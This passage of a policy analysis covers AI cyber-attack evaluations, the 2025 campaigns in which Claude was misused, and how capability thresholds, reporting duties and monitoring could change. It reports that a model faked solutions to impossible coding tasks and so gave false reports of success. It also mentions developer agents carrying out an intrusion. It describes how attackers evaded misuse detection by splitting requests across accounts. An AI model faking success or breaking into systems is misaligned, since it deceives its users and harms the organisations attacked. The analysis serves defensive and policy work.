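| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 31 of 58 | 25 of 58 |

The security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked with Anthropic on the tests. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same numbers of solved puzzles but gives the total number of puzzles as 48, so Opus 4's overall score was either 53 or 65 percent.

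Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy puzzles, which Anthropic roughly estimated would take a person less than an hour and a half. It solved only five of the 15 medium ones and three of the 14 hard ones.

Web applications were the model's best category, and the only break-in from the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in detail also used a web flaw. Anthropic noted in the card that attackers can test web attacks locally and that failures have few consequences. It therefore thought even a model with moderate success rates could meaningfully help attackers.

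Anthropic paid most attention to the network tests, which it considered the closest to real operations. Opus 4 solved the easy puzzle and one of the three medium ones. No Claude model had solved one of these before without help. Anthropic also tried Opus 4 on three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each, using Incalmo, a toolkit that helps models attack networks. This test was the most like the spies' arrangement, in which Claude also worked inside software that experts had designed for attacks. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three ranges but gave no scores, so readers of the card could not tell how far the model got.

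The card also describes dangers Anthropic was looking for, and two of them roughly match the campaigns. One was that elite attackers might run many operations in parallel, possibly with an "expert-distilled harness", meaning a scaffold with specialists' knowledge built in. The other was a large increase in small attacks by unsophisticated criminals. The spies fit the first description, except that Anthropic had economically catastrophic attacks in mind. The extortionist's thefts were small attacks like those in the second, though he was probably more skilled than the criminals it described.

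Anthropic concluded that the models did not "demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Neither campaign disproves this, since the reported harm from each fell far short of catastrophe. But the conclusion had little bearing on whether Claude could help someone extort 17 organisations.

The hacking scores led to no special safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, but the company had no hacking threshold that could have triggered them. It relied on training the models to refuse malicious coding requests, monitoring their use and banning offenders.

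Opus 4.1 went through less testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company's policy did not require new tests because the model was only slightly more capable than Opus 4. Anthropic ran some anyway, but it ran only part of the hacking suite because, it said, there was no formal threshold for hacking. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 puzzles, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Anthropic did not arrange new testing by government institutes.

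Another result in the addendum may be relevant to the false findings that troubled the spies. Anthropic gave Claude Code impossible programming tasks and checked whether it admitted this or faked a solution. With minimal instructions, Opus 4.1 faked a solution 52 percent of the time. When Anthropic told it not to, the rate fell to 18 percent. Rigging code is different from inventing a password, but both give the user a false report of success.

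Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published with Pattern Labs in July, reported that Opus 4 had become much better at multi-step attacks and at changing its approach when something failed. The weakness that matters most here is that it still had trouble keeping to a long plan when it ran into unexpected obstacles.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a similar profile. On more than 100 public puzzles, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, did about as well as the older o3. OpenAI also built five range scenarios and gave the model 30 tries at each. With only a goal and a login key, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, twice solved a scenario that required gaining higher privileges in a small network.

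OpenAI then repeated the scenarios, giving the models a rough plan as a hint. gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier ones. In one of these, the attacker makes a badly written web server expose cloud credentials, using the same type of flaw that Claude exploited in the published example from the espionage campaign. The smaller version became the first model to solve the online shop scenario, which involved moving between machines. Evidently, a person who knew how to get in could use the model to get results that it could not get unaided.

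Pattern Labs tested gpt-5-thinking separately, allowing it 50 turns per challenge. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and could not automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI decided that the GPT-5 series was below its High level for cyber ability. The first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level came out in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

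OpenAI cautioned that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the research organisation Palisade, entered GPT-5 in one of the year's hardest capture-the-flag competitions, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93 percent of the human competitors. The puzzles and set-up differed from OpenAI's, so the results do not conflict, but a reader of the system card alone would hardly have expected that ranking.

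### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google DeepMind, is based on the idea that a model can make attacks much easier without being able to complete one. It argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot of either. For example, an expert may take months to discover a previously unknown flaw. If a model cuts that to a day, far more people can carry out the attack, even if they do everything else by hand.

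The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by actors from more than 20 countries. Many of these were modest requests, such as research into a known flaw or help with a script. The researchers used these and other attack records to pick seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that use unknown flaws. They then used incident data and expert estimates to find the bottleneck stages in each type, and chose 50 unpublished Pattern Labs challenges that tested those stages.

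An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on staying hidden and similar skills, 30 percent on writing malware, 11 percent on reconnaissance and about 6 percent on exploiting flaws. It often got the syntax of commands wrong or kept retrying small variations of a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that current AI mainly helped them work faster and at larger scale.

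That judgment fits the espionage campaign well, since the techniques were familiar and the gain was in speed and scale. The stage-by-stage scores were less predictive: reconnaissance was among the tested model's weak points, yet it was one of the stages where Claude later needed the least guidance. Claude was a different and newer model, and the test allowed only 30 commands per challenge. An agent mapping a real network can easily use that many before it finds anything interesting.

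The framework suits a campaign in which people and AI share the work, because it considers how much time and money an attacker needs for each stage. However, the main published results are still the rates at which models solve puzzles. Someone would have to measure how much time or money a model saves an attacker at each stage.

### The UK institute's 32-step range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published results for a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model must combine reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft and lateral movement across several machines. The 32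 steps form nine milestones. A standard agent with the usual hacking tools can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven unsuccessful ones must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 was next best, averaging 16 steps.

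AISI also tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. None finished, and none averaged more than Opus 4.6, so at best they got about halfway. The comparison does not include Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, the models the attackers most likely used, but it does include Claude models released before and after them, so it is very unlikely that any of the three could have finished alone.

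The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, soon afterwards, a newer version finished the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

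### Why real attacks succeeded anyway

No model from 2025 could finish a simulated attack on an undefended network, yet in September 2025 Claude reportedly did most of the hands-on work in several successful attacks on real organisations. This is partly because "success" is defined differently in the two cases. On AISI's range, it means completing all 32 steps without help. Anthropic counted confirmed intrusions and did not report how many of them went through every stage. An agent that gets stuck after reaching Harrow's file server would fail the test even though it was able to read Harrow's files.

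Human help probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Opus 4 was known to have trouble keeping to a long plan after a setback. The spies' scaffold kept records of the attack and assigned short tasks, and the operators questioned results that looked wrong. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5, given a small token budget, would succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Such tasks are far shorter than a 20-hour attack, but that level of ability may be enough for an agent that is given short tasks.

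A few minutes of human help could turn a model that usually fails the test into one that usually succeeds. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting through each of nine milestones alone, it will finish the whole attack about 13 percent of the time (0.8^9). If a person can get it past a failed milestone up to twice per attack, it will finish about 74 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and they assume that setbacks are independent, which real ones are not.

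Human help explains less of Claude's performance on individual skills. In Anthropic's published example, Claude wrote a working exploit without help. This should not have surprised readers of the system card, which reported that Opus 4 had solved all 11 of the easy web puzzles.

Weaker targets are a good explanation for the extortion campaign's success. A model in a test has to attack the network it is given, while the criminal scanned thousands of gateways and went after whatever looked weak. An agent used this way could fail against nearly every company and still make its owner money. If he scanned 2,000 gateways, his 17 victims were less than 1 percent of them.

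The same explanation is harder to apply to the spies, who chose particular organisations and got into about one in eight. Real ministries and technology companies have security staff, and AISI's range had none. Some victims may still have had a forgotten server that was easier to break into than anything on the range, but their defences are unknown.

The remaining possibility is that the tests failed to draw out what the models could do. There is strong evidence that many tests stop too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. One recent model could handle hacking tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about four hours when given 50 million. AISI and Irregular had studied the same problem in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Google DeepMind's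 limit of 30 commands and Pattern Labs' limit of 50 turns look very tight by comparison, whereas the spies' scaffold could keep an operation going for days.

Larger token budgets alone do not close the gap, however. AISI gave Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 five runs each with up to 100 million tokens, and neither model finished. Five runs is a small sample, since a model that finishes 45 percent of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in 20. But neither model completed more than half the steps on average, so they were probably not close. AISI used a simple scaffold, so a better one might have helped more than extra tokens.

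In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months, and that the speed with which attackers had used them at scale stood out. Tests of a model working alone could not have predicted that speed, because it also depended on the scaffold and the operators.

Some tests pair a person with a language model, including CyberSecEval 3, which Rodriguez and colleagues mention. But Anthropic did not report a hacking test of this kind in its card for Opus 4, and neither did OpenAI for GPT-5. Without one, nobody can say how much of the difference between results on the range and in the real attacks was due to the people at the decision gates.

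## What should thresholds take from these cases?

Tests of a model working alone cannot measure what a skilled operator achieves with its help. The most common thresholds also leave this out. They cover help for novices and attacks without people, but in the espionage campaign skilled operators used a model.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggested that they may get less immediate value from AI. But Klein estimated that the espionage campaign would have needed about ten people without AI, which is a considerable saving.

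In another passage, the Forum referred to AI that can "automate, or scale up, portions or the entirety" of an attack. That wording would cover the campaign, but it is so broad that it would also cover a model that only wrote better scanning scripts.

Developers could close the gap by testing people and models together, by adding up the harm from many small crimes, or by reassessing a model after a confirmed attack. They could also leave the thresholds unchanged and concentrate on catching the attackers.

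### One operator, ten intrusions

Suppose a moderately skilled criminal can break into one company like Harrow Freight each month, or ten with a new model. The model never completes an attack alone in the developer's tests, because it gets stuck about three times per intrusion and needs a few minutes of human help each time. It uses only known techniques. The victims have ordinary defences, and each loses $200,000. Five hundred criminals of similar skill start using the model. All these figures are invented.

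The 500 criminals caused $100 million in losses a month before they had the model, and they cause $1 billion a month with it. The table shows how different kinds of threshold apply to this model.

| Kind of threshold | Does the model reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | No | Every intrusion needs a person |
| Help for novices | Unknown | The criminals could already break in without it |
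| Help for skilled attackers, measured by output | Yes | One person completes ten times as many intrusions |
| Much lower cost per intrusion | Probably | Labour per intrusion falls by 90 percent, though the model's fees offset part of the saving |
| Catastrophic harm in a single incident | No | Each victim loses $200,000 |
| Total added harm | Depends on the limit | Losses rise by $900 million a month |

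The wording of OpenAI's High level and the tests for it could lead to different ratings. A model that raises one person's output tenfold seems to remove a bottleneck to scaling, which would fit the wording. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) requires strong results on all three of the company's hacking tests, which cover professional-level puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks. Models work alone in all three, so the model in this example would fail the network test and probably miss the High rating.

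### Testing people and models together

Google and Meta have already replaced full automation with uplift in their thresholds. The best argument for this change is that in both 2025 campaigns, people gave direction and the AI did most of the work. A threshold that requires full automation would not be met while people still direct the AI, which is when they are most productive.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a suitable test, a controlled trial in which researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give only one group the AI. For hacking, both groups could get the same scanners, search engine and simulated companies, and the researchers could count how many companies each person breaks into in a week. The difference between the groups would be obvious in the example above.

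Smaller differences are much harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 90 people in each group to distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 30 percent one. Few developers could recruit 180 professional hackers. Students are easier to find, but a trial with them would reveal little about how much a state's hackers gain from AI.

Developers would also have to decide how much uplift is too much. The Forum noted that frameworks use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without defining them, which leaves the decision to each company's judgment and makes results hard to compare.

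Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI, while Amazon counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include rival models, each new release might add too little to count under Amazon's wording, even though thirteen successive releases that each raised an attacker's output by 20 percent would together raise it more than tenfold.

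An easier approximation would be to let the model attack a simulated network, give it one correct hint each time it gets stuck, and count the hints it needs to finish. OpenAI did something similar when it gave GPT-5 a rough plan. A model that needs three hints is much more useful to a criminal than one that needs 50, even though neither can finish alone. One limitation is that a real operator's hints, unlike scripted ones, may be wrong.

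### Adding up ordinary victims

The case for counting scale is that 5,000 ordinary thefts a month can do as much damage as one disaster, and AI agents make it easy to reach that scale. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it concluded that severe hacking risks are best assessed across whole campaigns instead of single actions.

OpenAI still excludes much ordinary crime. It distinguishes sustained, coordinated operations, which often use custom tools, from "conventional cyber abuse", which includes phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. The espionage campaign clearly belongs in the more serious category. The extortion campaign is harder to place, because the operator chose victims opportunistically but used custom malware and coerced organisations across several sectors. The 500 criminals in the example would probably count as conventional abusers,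 regardless of how many companies they robbed.

Total harm is a poor basis for a threshold applied before release, because it depends on how many criminals adopt the model, which the developer can't know in advance. The same model would add losses of $90 million a month with 50 criminals using it and $900 million with 500. Even after release, the developer would have to estimate how many of the thefts would have happened anyway, or with a competitor's model.

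A threshold based on intrusions per operator avoids most of these problems, because a developer can measure that number before release. It would still overstate a criminal's gain if something else limited him. For example, if he broke into ten companies a month but only had time to negotiate with three, the other seven intrusions might bring him nothing. But those seven companies would still have to deal with a break-in, so the measure should include them.

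### Reassessing a model after an attack

A confirmed campaign shows a developer what real attackers achieved with a scaffold they built themselves, which is evidence its own tests lacked. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to update their threat models with incident reports and threat intelligence. A stronger rule would require the company to retest the released model and reconsider its rating.

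Anthropic could have done this after the espionage campaign by rebuilding the scaffold as far as the logs allowed, running it in a simulated network, and removing the human approvals one at a time. That would have shown whether the operation needed those approvals or the spies included them only as a precaution.

One objection is that the rule takes effect only after people have been hurt. In the example, a criminal could break into ten companies before anyone began a reassessment. A more serious objection is that a company would have a reason to confirm fewer attacks if each confirmation forced it to reassess a profitable model. Anthropic disclosed both campaigns voluntarily, and a rule that penalized disclosure could discourage the next report. A narrow trigger would reduce the burden of reassessment, for example by covering only cases where an AI ran commands inside a victim's network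 at several attack stages.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why OpenAI slowed its work and changed its framework: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's own agents carried out the intrusion, so it is a precedent for changing a framework after an attack, but not for re-rating a model that customers misused.

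### Duties to report

Laws that require incident reporting would make it harder for companies to avoid a reassessment by staying quiet. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law probably would not have covered either campaign if it had been in force in 2025. Customer misuse generally becomes reportable when it causes harm through a catastrophic risk, and the reported harm was far below the law's minimum.

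The European Union's code of practice may cover more cases. Companies that sign it must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. These incidents include serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum death toll or financial loss. The theft of patient records in the extortion campaign could plausibly qualify, though the AI Office would have to decide whether the model's role was closely enough connected to the harm.

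In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand its AI safety law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover conduct like the Hugging Face intrusion but not the 2025 campaigns, in which customers misused a released model.

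Governor Gavin Newsom published broader recommendations on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Of these proposals, none of which is law, independent testing during deployment comes closest to the reassessment rule, because it would give someone other than the developer a reason to re-examine a released model.

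### Keeping the bar high and watching users

Most misuse is not catastrophic, and defenders need the same models as attackers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) therefore argues against limiting advanced models to a few approved partners. It proposes giving many defenders access, with stricter identity checks and monitoring for people who want more powerful or permissive models. It also points out that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models, so restricting only the best ones leaves them with alternatives.

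Monitoring can burden many honest users even when it works well. Suppose 100,000 people use a model for security work and 100 are attackers. A monitor that flags 90 percent of attackers and 2 percent of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 2,000 honest users. The Frontier Model Forum also warned that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements and could lose access to useful AI.

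The weakness of this approach is that both 2025 campaigns happened under a policy of monitoring and bans. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign fairly quickly, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. But the same delay allows more harm when attacks are faster. A criminal who completes ten intrusions a month will complete four or five in two weeks, while without the model he would probably still be working on his first.

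The spies also split harmful requests into harmless-looking steps and spread them across accounts. The Forum listed both methods as ways to evade automated detection. Identity checks would make it harder to replace a banned account, but people can forge credentials or misuse a real employer's name.

A developer can lower a threshold without withholding the model. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, logged-in users kept access to its hacking-related abilities by default, and only people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect very little traffic. The objection that lower thresholds burden defenders therefore depends on which safeguards those thresholds trigger. A developer could set a low threshold for monitoring and identity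 checks and keep a high one for limiting release.

### What developers changed

OpenAI's hacking ratings rose quickly after the campaigns. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached High but expected its models to do so soon. On 10 December, it announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. It cited puzzle results that had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Anthropic's disclosure of the espionage campaign, less than four weeks before the announcement, may have influenced OpenAI, but the company did not mention it.

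On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It failed a scenario that required avoiding security software. Irregular also tested it on scenarios that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, and it solved none.

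OpenAI called the rating precautionary, because it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was at High but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, writing that the model was the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

The GPT-5.3-Codex card offers the best hint that real attacks shaped OpenAI's tests. OpenAI analysed earlier incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack towards a goal, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It then matched a test to each skill. But OpenAI did not name the incidents in its assessment, and neither 2025 campaign caused severe harm by its definition.

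On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first Critical rating. GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting with an ordinary user's rights. OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and admitted that the safeguards would hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted.

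OpenAI's explanation of Critical in that announcement was looser than its framework. The framework requires the model to develop exploits "without human intervention", but the announcement described a model that does so "without a person guiding each step". The spies approved a few steps but did not guide each one. Under the looser wording, a model could therefore meet the human-involvement condition while people still controlled the decision points. To count as Critical, it would also need to find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.

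OpenAI named only one attack in the Astra announcement, the Hugging Face intrusion, which had informed one of its tests. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, in early November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. The earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber had been rated High. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI limited high-risk tools to approved network addresses and added oversight for work on critical infrastructure.

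Anthropic cited the campaigns as a reason for better safeguards. It announced new detection methods alongside its August 2025 account of the extortion campaign. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues pointed to the espionage campaign and reported that Anthropic was developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps or choose their own route through a network, the behaviour that made the campaign unusual.

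Anthropic had also started blocking some requests in real time on its most capable models, including requests for ransomware development and mass data theft. It introduced a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved security staff keep using the models for riskier work that defenders also do. Guru and colleagues said their wider study of banned accounts had shaped these safeguards, but they did not present them as a change to a capability threshold.

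### Scaffolds built after release

Every test before release uses the scaffolds that exist at the time. OpenAI promises to use the best ones available, but an attacker can build a better one the following month, and the model's rating will not change by itself. Guru and colleagues expect that as more attackers learn to use AI for the same techniques, scaffolding will separate the most dangerous from the rest.

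A modest improvement at each milestone can make a model much more likely to complete an attack. If a new scaffold checks the model's work and raises its chance of passing each of nine milestones from 80 to 95 percent, the model's chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 13 percent (0.8^9) to about 63 percent (0.95^9), without further training.

Developers can add some margin for this when they set a threshold, but they have to guess its size. OpenAI's April 2026 plan relies partly on measures that work after release, such as stricter blocking, lower usage limits, new identity checks and removing access. These work only while the developer runs the model on its own service. If attackers can download the model, they can keep using their copy with every scaffold they build later.
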